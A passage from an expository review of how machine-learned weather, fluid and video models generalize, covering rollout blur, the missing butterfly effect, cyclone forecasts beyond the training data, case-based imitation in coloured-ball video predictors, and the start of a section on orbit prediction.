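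Rollouts make this problem worse because the averaged forecast becomes the next input. If a ball may pass a post on the left or on the right, its average position is at the post, and a correct rule of motion applied to that position predicts a collision that happens in neither future. Subich and colleagues suspect that training on rollouts creates a similar tension between making each forecast accurate and making it a good starting point for the next step.

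### Sharp forecasts of impossible weather

Sharp output doesn't show that a model has learned the dynamics. When Mathieu and colleagues rolled out their adversarial network, its frames stayed realistic but soon looked nothing like the true future. A forecast that differs from what happened may still be a possible outcome, but its realism alone doesn't show that.

A generator can score well even if many of its samples are impossible. In the bright-pixel example, suppose it decides by a separate coin toss whether to light each of the two places. A quarter of its samples then have two bright pixels and a quarter have none, though exactly one place is always lit in reality. Its expected score under the formula that trains FGN is still 0.5, the same as for a generator that always lights exactly one, because the formula scores each place separately. Alet and colleagues make the same point about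 a collection of separate models, one for each location on Earth. They conjecture that FGN mostly avoids the problem because the same 32 random numbers influence the whole globe, which makes coordinated variation easier to learn than independent variation.

WeatherNext 3 only partly escapes this problem. Rasp and colleagues write that its loss lets the model "cheat" on how the weather in different places varies together. Individual forecasts contain faint hexagons that match the network's internal grid, most visibly in rain. In the part of the model that predicts temperature at weather stations, a single forecast can be too warm or too cold across the whole world, and the size of this error makes a physically unrealistic jump every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. The medians and probabilities across all 64 forecasts are largely free of these faults, so the faults matter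 mostly to someone following one forecast hour by hour, rather than someone checking the chance of frost tomorrow.

A forecast can also have a realistic power spectrum and still be unrealistic. Shifting each wave in a real weather map by a random amount would preserve the power at each wavelength but destroy the fronts and storms. In the GOES-East comparison, one model smoothed its cloud forecasts and added spurious detail at scales of around 50 km.

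Scores that combine several locations are more demanding. In the bright-pixel example, the total brightness is always 1, so a generator that always lights one pixel scores a perfect 0 on the total, while the coin-tossing one scores 0.125. Alet and colleagues ran tests of this kind on averages and maxima over regions from 120 to 3,828 km across, and FGN beat GenCast on at least 99 per cent of them. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) adds a similar check to training through a loss term for the spread of forecasts at different spatial scales. Such scores can still miss visible faults. WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts showed no systematic loss of skill over larger regions, even though the hexagons were clearly visible in individual maps.

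## Weather and fluid emulators tested against known physics

The physics of fluids and weather is well understood, so researchers can check whether an emulator responds as the real system would and how closely its forecasts match recorded data. Many of these emulators train on squared error, which blurs forecasts and gives almost no weight to faint, fine-scale detail. In a long rollout, that detail can eventually determine what happens at large scales.

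### Why faint waves matter in a long rollout

A pattern along a line is a sum of waves. Each has an amplitude and a wavenumber, which is the number of times it repeats along the line. The squared error of a forecast is proportional to the sum of the squared errors in these waves. If the main wave has amplitude 1 and a fine ripple has amplitude 0.001, a 1 per cent error in the main wave's amplitude adds 0.0001 to the sum, while leaving out the ripple adds only 0.000001. Getting the ripple right therefore does very little to reduce a squared-error training loss.

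Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, in *PDE-Refiner* (2023), measured the cost of this neglect on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test system:

u_t + u u_x + u_xx + ν u_xxxx = 0

Here u is the height of the pattern, subscripts denote derivatives in time t and position x, and ν is the viscosity. The term u u_x multiplies waves together, so waves with wavenumbers 60 and 57 produce waves with wavenumbers 117 and 3. An error in a fine ripple therefore soon causes an error in a broad wave, which chaos then amplifies.

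PDE-Refiner makes an ordinary forecast of the next state, then refines it much as a diffusion model would. Each round of refinement adds noise weak enough to hide only the faintest detail, and the noise gets weaker with each round. In training, the network receives the previous state, along with the true next state plus noise of strength σ, and the loss is the squared error of its noise estimate. An error in the implied next state therefore counts 1/σ² times as much as it would under ordinary squared error. At the weakest noise level, where σ² is 0.0000002, it counts five million times as much.

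The table shows how long, in simulated seconds, rollouts stayed closely correlated with the true solution.

| Method | Accurate rollout |
|---|---|
| One-step squared error | 75.4 |
| Squared error, with an extra past state as input | 61.7 |
| Squared error, with four times as many parameters | 79.7 |
| Loss that gives fine waves extra weight | 66.9 |
| Second network that predicts the first one's errors | 75.7 |
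| PDE-Refiner, one refinement | 89.8 |
| PDE-Refiner, three refinements | 97.5 |

The extra past state improved one-step forecasts but shortened the accurate rollout. Giving fine waves extra weight also shortened it, because the main waves became less accurate. When Lippe and colleagues cut the grid from 256 points to 32, which removes the fine waves, PDE-Refiner did no better than the ordinary network. This is the best evidence that fine detail explains PDE-Refiner's gain on the finer grid. The ordinary network did about equally well on both grids, so it had not used the finer detail. On a two-dimensional turbulent flow, where the fine waves are stronger relative to the main ones, PDE-Refiner extended the accurate rollout by only 10 per cent.

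Later work is still addressing the same failure. *PDESpectralRefiner* (2025) calls long-term stability one of the most challenging problems in the field and extends the denoising approach. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) compared two common designs on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The Fourier neural operator, which works on the waves directly, had better baseline accuracy than DeepONet but deteriorated more in rollouts. The paper's explanation is that small errors in the waves re-enter the forecast at every step.

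### Whether tiny errors grow as they should

In a simple chaotic system, a small error ε grows exponentially, as εe^(λt), and reaches size 1 after a time ln(1/ε)/λ. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller always adds the same amount of time, so better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. The atmosphere should behave differently, because errors in small motions such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones. If an error takes a week to spread from the second-largest scale of motion to the largest, half a week to reach the second-largest from the one below, and so on, it reaches the largest scale within 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, however small it was at first. Meteorologists call this fixed limit the butterfly effect.

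In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a set of four networks that predict global weather 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours ahead. They started forecasts from almost identical states and measured how far the winds spread apart. In ICON, a physics-based model, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In Pangu-Weather they grew very slowly, and according to LMU Munich's account of the study, the model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. In a follow-up with more models, Selz and Craig (2026) found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no accelerated growth, and in the others the acceleration came only from numerical noise.

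Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the slow growth of errors in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* and traced it to the training data. They used Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, and trained networks of the same design on records of it that varied in completeness. Networks that received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. In networks that received every variable at every time step, tiny errors grew rapidly, as they should, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. All the networks used squared error, so the averaging that causes blur is unlikely to be the main reason the butterfly effect is missing.

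Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. With 24-hour steps, its errors grew slowly and its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much as they did in ICON, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that coarse data let a network learn the average influence of small, fast motions without their rapid error growth. However, the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps per day, so ordinary rollout errors have more chances to accumulate. The Lorenz tests partly address this problem, because networks trained only on the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the one-hour network's error growth "butterfly-like" because the network produced too much fine-scale variation and, unlike in physics-based models, its errors did not always grow fastest where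 it was raining.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. Friction and mixing erase information about earlier weather, so running the physical equations backwards makes small errors grow rapidly. Yet one network predicted past weather usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart. In the Lorenz system, the ability to predict the past disappeared when the training data were complete, so the network trained on coarse data had evidently learned the smoother, more reversible behaviour of that record. The researchers therefore reject the interpretation that the networks learn weather without any physics, as a sequence of pictures that can be played in either direction.

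The missing butterfly effect probably does little harm to everyday forecasts. Measurements of current weather still contain large errors, and large initial errors grow at similar rates in learned and physics-based models. The missing effect matters more for anyone using a learned model to study the limits of predictability.

Newer models that produce many possible forecasts have a related fault. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts per model from a single starting date. In the physics-based ensemble, energy moved from smaller motions to larger ones, as theory predicts. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics solver with learned parts, reproduced this transfer, but its small-scale errors didn't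 grow as they should. The three purely learned models, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but failed to reproduce the transfer at wavelengths below roughly 800 km. Because the test covered only one starting date, it can't show how often these failures occur.

### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Other experiments support the view that weather networks learn physics. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) disturbed Pangu-Weather in four ways whose outcomes are well known. They expected each local disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevented it.

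They began with the average weather for a season, x̄, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. A forecast from x̄ would normally drift, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is the network and f is any added heating. With no disturbance, the state stays at x̄, so any change must come from the disturbance.

In the first experiment, researchers warmed the simulated air over part of the tropics by 0.1 degrees a day. The winds near the heating formed the pattern that theory predicts, and over 20 days a train of large waves spread into both hemispheres. In the second, they added a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific in winter. Within two days a storm formed at the surface to its east, and others followed. The same trough in summer conditions produced much weaker storms.

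The third experiment started with a dip in the pressure pattern about 5 km up, without the winds that would normally accompany it. Outside the tropics, air normally flows along lines of equal pressure, so this is an unnatural starting state. A physics-based model would probably need modification to run the test. After one hour, Pangu-Weather's air was moving towards the dip at about 5 metres per second. By three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and begun turning clockwise, as expected from the Earth's rotation in the northern hemisphere. By six hours it was blowing almost along the pressure lines. The 1-, 3- and 6-hour forecasts form a coherent sequence even though they came from separately trained networks.

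In the fourth experiment, Hakim and Masanam added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic in Pangu-Weather. Lows less than about 5 hPa (hectopascals, a unit of pressure) below normal did not strengthen, while deeper ones grew quickly into hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, a low that had grown rapidly in the original run decayed instead. Real hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour, so Pangu-Weather passed this counterfactual test.

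Hakim and Masanam judged the results against theory and earlier studies and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the results show that the responses had the right form but do not establish that they had the right size. They also built the disturbances for the storm and hurricane tests from statistical patterns in real weather, so the network might have been continuing familiar local patterns on an unfamiliar background. That explanation works less well for the windless dip and the dry hurricane, because the real atmosphere has few examples of either.

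### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Learning how ordinary storms develop may not be enough to predict exceptional ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. A "gray swan" is an event physically possible but absent from the historical record.

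They prepared five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015:

- the full record
- the record without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above
- a control of the same size that kept the strong cyclones and left out other moments at random
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific

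They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, storms strengthened at first, then leveled off near 988 hPa and barely got below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in training, these networks predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on the full record reached Category 5, but every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa. The control networks did about as well as those trained on the full record, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

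Standard scores did not reveal this failure. Networks trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest ones. Sun and colleagues note that large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's path, and such winds are common in any training set.

The training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, so the networks had not simply learned that pressure never falls below that value. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water. Training on deep storms outside the tropics evidently did not help the networks predict equally deep tropical cyclones.

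The networks did transfer what they learned between oceans. Those trained without strong Atlantic cyclones still predicted that the test cyclones there would intensify, many of them to well below 970 hPa, and the same was true for the western Pacific. On 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on all the data. A network that had only memorized what happens at each location could not have made these predictions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) applies the same idea to Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, for which similar events elsewhere could serve as examples.

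Sun and colleagues also checked a law that relates wind to pressure in a cyclone. At distance r from the centre, a wind of speed V should satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the full-record networks broke this balance about as badly as those from networks without strong cyclones. Breaking it therefore can't explain why only the second group missed the strongest storms. It also shows that a network can predict a storm's strength fairly well while getting the relation between its winds and pressures wrong.

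Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, but they expect that other models that learn the same way can't extrapolate either. They consider it more promising to add artificial strong cyclones from physics-based or theoretical models to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) present a method for generating such unobserved storms. By slightly changing the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022), they produced a storm that turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms would need careful physical checks before anyone trained a forecasting model on them.

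### Hurricane forecasting in 2026

By 2026, learned models were among the best hurricane forecasters in use. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model. Earlier networks predicted hurricanes that were too weak, partly because they trained on maps with grid cells about 28 km wide, which are too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds. WeatherNext Cyclones trains on those maps and on expert records of nearly 5,000 cyclones, including their wind speeds. It uses the FGN method to generate 50 or more possible forecasts.

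The model from Alet, Andersson and colleagues predicted the positions of cyclones from 2023 and 2024 five days ahead with an average error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's ensemble and 335 km for GenCast. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialized American hurricane model with a much finer grid. Alet, Andersson and colleagues also scored forecasts of rapid intensification by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total number of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. Their model scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for leading operational models.

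DeepMind's model has also done well in live use. In September, the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that it had been the most accurate model of the year so far, beating the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first predicted it farther west, towards southeastern Louisiana.

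These storms happened after the training data ended, so the model can't have memorized them. Its accuracy on wind speed and rapid intensification is also harder to explain by broad winds alone than its accuracy on tracks. Alet, Andersson and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. The results do not contradict the withheld-cyclone experiment, because the records used to train WeatherNext Cyclones include very strong storms. They show that a network can forecast extreme storms when it has trained on suitable examples, but not how it would handle a storm stronger than any in its records.

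Other evidence on extremes is mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 cyclones. The two operational models among them improved on the European Centre's ensemble by a larger proportion near cyclones than globally, which suggests that they are not generally weak on dangerous weather. However, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sharp turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

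Forecasters can use learned and physics-based models together. The National Hurricane Center already averages several forecasts into a consensus. When Alet, Andersson and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to a version of that consensus, track forecasts improved by 28 per cent on average and intensity forecasts by 6 per cent. WeatherNext Cyclones often makes different errors from physics-based models, so each can offset some of the other's mistakes. At longer lead times, the consensus without WeatherNext Cyclones still predicted intensity better than WeatherNext Cyclones did alone. Human forecasters still make the final decision, as the headline of eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) notes.

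## Coloured balls: matching appearance to the nearest training example

The weather networks trained without strong cyclones predicted storms that levelled off near the strongest in their data. Video predictors also tend towards familiar values in a much simpler setting, where coloured balls move across a plain background. Kang and colleagues built this setting so that they knew the exact law behind every video and could choose which speeds, sizes and colours appeared in training. They concluded that the predictors generalize in a "case-based" way, meaning that in an unfamiliar situation a model imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule.

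### The simulator and the measurements

Kang and colleagues generated the videos with Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine. They used three kinds of motion. In uniform motion, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. In collisions, two balls meet head-on and rebound without losing energy, so the conservation of energy and momentum determines their speeds afterwards. In parabolic motion, a ball thrown sideways falls under constant gravity. All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass.

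The simulated world is 10 units wide, and each video shows 3.2 seconds of it in 32 frames. In training, the balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. The out-of-distribution tests used balls that were smaller or larger than those in training, slower than 0.8 or faster than 4.5 units per second, or outside the training range in both size and speed.

The predictors were video diffusion models with 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters. Kang and colleagues trained them from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, so the models had no earlier exposure to moving objects. Each model received the first three frames of a video and generated the rest.

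To score a generated video, a program averages the positions of a ball's coloured pixels to find its centre, and takes the change in the centre from frame to frame as the velocity. It skips frames in which part of the ball is out of view, and for collisions it counts only the frames after impact. The error is the average difference from the simulator's velocity,

e = (1 / N|T|) Σ |v − v̂|

where the sum runs over the N balls and the set T of usable frames.

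### Accurate only inside the training range

The table shows the errors for uniform motion. The error for true videos comes from the measuring procedure alone.

| Source of the video | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator (true video) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 310-million-parameter model, 3 million videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| 89.5-million-parameter model, 3 million videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
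| Stable Video Diffusion, further trained on the balls | 0.051 | 0.908 |

The 310-million-parameter model was almost as accurate as the measurement allows on familiar speeds and sizes, but its error was about 36 times larger on unfamiliar ones. The task had not become harder, since the constant-velocity baseline would still predict all of these videos correctly.

More data and larger models didn't help. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million videos, the 89.5-million-parameter model's error outside the training range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. For collisions and falling balls, too, errors were about ten times larger outside the training range than inside it.

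Kang and colleagues checked several other explanations. The encoder that compresses the frames lost little information about speed, since true videos had an error of 0.0105 after passing through it and back, against 0.0099 before. Missing information in the frames did not appear to be the cause either, because giving the model the starting state as numbers or as a written description made collision forecasts outside the training range worse, especially with the written description. To test whether training from scratch had held the models back, they also tried Stable Video Diffusion, which had already learned from internet video. It did worse than the models trained from scratch, but it was also less accurate on familiar balls, so its result is weak evidence about what pretraining can do in general.

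### Missing speeds and mirrored videos

To find out what the model did instead of following the law, Kang and colleagues removed a band of speeds from the middle of the training range. In one experiment, the model trained only on balls moving at 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0 units per second. When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two training bands, although nothing in the scene could have changed its speed.

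With a narrower gap, the model continued most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding a few middle speeds back into the wide gap also helped, even though the number of videos stayed at 200,000. The coverage of speeds therefore mattered more than the number of videos.

Collisions gave a similar result in two dimensions. Each collision has two starting speeds, so it corresponds to a point on a plane, and the researchers cut square holes out of the region that the training set covered. When a hole had training examples on all sides, the error inside it was about as small as the error on familiar collisions. Beyond the outer edge of the training region, errors were large. The success inside the holes is evidence of learning, because the model accurately predicted collisions that were not in its training set, and their outcomes depend on both speeds and both masses.

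Flipping training videos horizontally, a common way to enlarge a data set, introduced a new kind of error in an experiment by Kang and colleagues. They trained one model on balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and another on the same videos with some flipped, so that balls moved both ways. They then tested both models on slower balls, at 1.0 to 2.5. The first model made the balls too fast but kept their direction. The second sometimes made a slow ball reverse just after the opening frames, even though every flipped video obeys the law of inertia.

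Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treated a reversed training video as the closest match. That can't be literally true if the match includes direction. A ball moving right at 1.0 differs in velocity by 1.5 from one moving right at 2.5, but by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5. If the model matched speed and ignored direction, the two would be equally close, which would explain the occasional reversals. Either way, the reversals show that the model had not learned to continue the motion in its input.

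### When colour and motion disagree

If a model imitates similar examples, its forecasts depend on which features determine similarity. Kang and colleagues compared colour, size, speed and shape two at a time. To compare colour with shape, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then started test videos with blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the blue balls turned into squares and the red squares turned into balls. The model kept each object's colour and changed its shape to the one paired with that colour in training.

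When colour conflicted with size, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 tests. Across all pairs of attributes, it favoured colour most, then size, then speed, then shape. This order stayed the same when the researchers replaced the encoder with one from another video generator, CogVideo.

These tests mostly used extreme values, such as speeds of 1.0 and 4.0. With a continuous range of values, the conflicts were milder. The model usually kept both the size and the speed it was given, and when colour and size conflicted, it changed the size only slightly. Colour still strongly affected speed. After training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, a model made slow blue balls move much faster than in the opening frames. In a control experiment with only red balls, forecasts stayed accurate even at the extremes. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the error depends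 on colour, which does not affect how a ball moves.

The order probably depends on how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball changes all of its pixels, while turning it into a square that just encloses it changes only the corners, whose total area is (4 − π)/π, or about 27 per cent, of the ball's. A test example therefore differs in fewer pixels from a training example with the right colour and the wrong shape than from one with the right shape and the wrong colour.

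Kang and colleagues tested this idea with balls and rings. Turning a ring into a ball means filling in the hole, which changes many more pixels than squaring off a ball. In this experiment the models no longer always kept an object's colour, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. The models therefore don't follow a fixed ranking of attributes. Which attribute they keep probably depends on how large each object is and how it is drawn, although nobody has yet measured the distances in the compressed arrays that the models work with.

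Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, studied the conflict between colour and motion in more detail. They trained models on videos of a weight oscillating on a spring, in which red weights always moved slowly and blue ones quickly. They then gave weights the opposite colour without changing their motion. In three models that received only eight frames of motion, 67 of 192 forecasts switched to the speed that matched the colour. Models that received 65 frames kept to the observed speed even when the colour cues were stronger. The link also worked in reverse, with fast motion tending to turn a weight of ambiguous colour blue.

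Changing the order of training largely fixed the fault. Wang and colleagues took a pretrained video generator with 1.3 billion parameters and trained one copy directly on videos of the red and blue weights. They trained another copy on videos of grey weights first, so that it had to learn the motion without colour. When colour and motion later conflicted, the copy that started with grey videos followed the motion in 80.5 per cent of 128 tests, compared with 9.4 per cent for the other. That copy also had more training overall, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because training the smaller models 20 times as long raised the share of forecasts that followed the motion only from 52 to 60 per cent, across a range of colours.

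This repair requires someone to know which cue is misleading and to remove it from part of the data. That is easy with simulated weights, but it would be much harder to collect driving videos in which the scene gives no clue to speed. Wang and colleagues point out that in ordinary footage, vehicles move faster on highways than on residential streets.

### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better when a test combined familiar parts in a new way. Kang and colleagues tested this with PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Every scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, or templates. The researchers kept 10 templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. All the objects started at rest, so the models received only the first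 frame.

Ten people then judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics. On new templates, they found 67 per cent of the videos implausible after the model had trained on 6 templates, 18 per cent after 30 and 10 per cent after 60. On familiar templates the figure was never above 3 per cent, so a test on familiar scenes alone would not have shown this improvement. A smaller model trained on all 60 templates did worse, with 24 per cent of its videos on new templates judged implausible.

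The number of videos rose with the number of templates, from 600,000 to 6 million, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. The low error on familiar templates suggests that 600,000 videos were enough to learn those scenes. The judges also relied on their first impression, and a video can look plausible but show the wrong outcome.

In simpler tests, the models could combine some motions they had only seen separately. One model was trained on videos in which either a blue square moved while a red ball stayed still, or the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. It correctly predicted scenes in which both moved. Another learned collisions and bounces from separate videos and could predict a collision followed by a bounce. But when none of the bounce videos in the training data included a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished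 after a collision in its predictions. Kang and colleagues think the model had switched to imitating the bounce videos.

Some wrong predictions come from ambiguity in the image rather than from a shortcut. If a ball is falling towards a gap almost exactly its own width, a difference of one pixel can decide whether it passes through. A model that has learned the right law can still predict the wrong outcome, because the image isn't precise enough to determine it. Kang and colleagues therefore doubt that images alone are enough to model physics accurately, at least in cases this close.

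### How literally the models copy

Later work often repeats the conclusion about imitation in a strong form. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), for example, describes video generators as mimicking the nearest example from the training range. Taken literally, this means a model given motion at an unfamiliar speed would continue it at the closest speed in its training data.

Kang and colleagues' results don't fit the literal reading that the model copies the nearest training example. Inside the holes in the collision data, copying the nearest training collision would usually have produced larger errors than those measured. The average error for uniform motion, 0.427, also looks too small. If the unfamiliar test speeds were spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and from 4.5 to 6.0, returning the nearest training speed would give an average error of about 1.0. Even if a third of the tests involved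 only unusual sizes and had no error, the average would be about 0.7. This estimate is rough because it depends on how the tests were divided, but it suggests that the predictions went some way beyond the training speeds.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison using image generators. They trained diffusion models to draw simple shapes with a requested numerical property, such as a circle with a radius of 12 pixels. They then requested values outside the training range and compared the models with a rule that always returns the nearest training value. The table shows how often the models and the rule were correct within a small tolerance.

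| Skill | Training values | Model | Nearest-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| Position | A central square | 29.7% | 0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 52.5% | 0% |

The models beat the rule on all four skills, but their success was limited. In every training run, the model drew correct circles up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27 pixels onwards, where the circles began to look square. Rotation accuracy varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Four of ten runs were accurate at every angle, while three failed badly near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no reliable difference to any of the skills.

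Accuracy also depended on how the model represented images. The figures in the table are for models that work directly on pixels. When Sethi and colleagues used a compressed representation, as Kang and colleagues and most video generators do, accuracy on unfamiliar sizes fell to 7.1 per cent, the same as that of the nearest-value rule. Dividing the compressed image more finely raised it to 36.1 per cent. Some of what looks like imitation in video models may therefore come from how they compress and divide the frames.

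Sethi and colleagues also separated the effect of variety from that of quantity, which the experiment with falling objects could not do. They kept the number of images in the training set fixed and varied how many combinations of colour and shape it included. With about 15,000 images, accuracy on new combinations was around 40 per cent when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and 100 per cent when it had appeared in six or more. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. This supports Kang and colleagues' view that the variety of combinations drove their improvement from 67 to 10 per cent.

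The comparison with video is limited because an image generator is given the size or angle to draw, whereas a video predictor has to work out the speed from the frames and then keep it constant. Still, in both sets of experiments, diffusion models fill gaps between training examples well and can go slightly beyond them, but farther out their output becomes unreliable and often drifts back towards values seen in training.

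Large pretrained video generators can fail in another way. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three of them for specific physical conditions, such as weaker or stronger gravity, and measured those conditions in the generated motion. In CogVideoX, the random starting noise largely determined the gravity. One choice of noise gave about 11.4 metres per second squared whether the request was for 5 or 15, and another gave about 7.1. The nearest-value rule fitted none of the eight combinations of model and physical system that had enough usable clips to test.

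This is weak evidence against Kang and colleagues' account, because most of the prompts were text, while Kang's models received frames that showed the motion. Khanbayov and Kurban also used older generators and very simple scenes, and many of the clips contained no measurable motion. But their result suggests that averaging over many choices of noise could make gravity look like a single default value that no individual video has.

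### Texture and background

Colour is the only surface cue with evidence this clear. Kang and colleagues used plain backgrounds because rich textures could have distracted the models from the physics. A direct test of texture or background would follow the design of the spring experiment. It would train a predictor on videos in which, for example, objects on grass always move slowly and objects on concrete always move quickly, then swap the surfaces. The available studies test these cues less directly.

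In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) gave four video generators a first frame and a written description of a property that the frame didn't show. One description said that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses, but the generated tea poured like water. Human raters judged 47 of 119 such videos physically plausible, and 34 of those 47 ignored the stated property. One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34, often because the robot in its videos barely moved. Of the 26 plausible videos from the other three generators, 13 ignored the property. These results suggest that appearance outweighs a written description, but the generators may make little use of any text.

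Appearance can also affect a model's prediction error. The model V-JEPA 2 predicts learned summaries of hidden parts of a video, and some researchers treat a high prediction error as a sign that an event is physically surprising. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that shifting the colours or darkening the picture throughout a clip lowered this error, even though the events stayed the same. This is a reason to distrust the error as a measure of physical surprise, but it doesn't show that the model expected different motion.

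The closest evidence on backgrounds comes from Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026), in *CRONOS*. They rendered realistic falls, collisions and disappearances behind objects, and changed the object's colour, the kind of object, the scene or the camera angle one at a time. They measured how much the quality of the generated videos changed, compared with the change from new random noise alone. Recolouring the object generally had the smallest effect, while a new scene or camera angle had a larger one. However, a new scene could also change the height of a fall, and therefore the correct outcome. A drop in quality also doesn't prove that the model had been using the background to predict motion.

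The effect of camera angle is easier to interpret, because moving the camera leaves the event unchanged. All the generators were sensitive to camera angle, which suggests that their forecasts depend on how an event looks on screen as well as on what is happening. Giving the models five opening frames instead of one made quality more consistent in 10 of 12 comparisons and less consistent in none. This fits the spring experiment, in which colour had less influence when the model received more frames of motion.

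## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applies to cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the force law behind them. Their network predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems absent from its training data. When they trained it further to output forces, it got the forces wrong.

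### Ten million solar systems

The training data contained 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with one to ten planets. The simulation ignored gravity between planets, so every planet followed an exact Kepler ellipse. Half of the sequences gave positions every week and half every six months.

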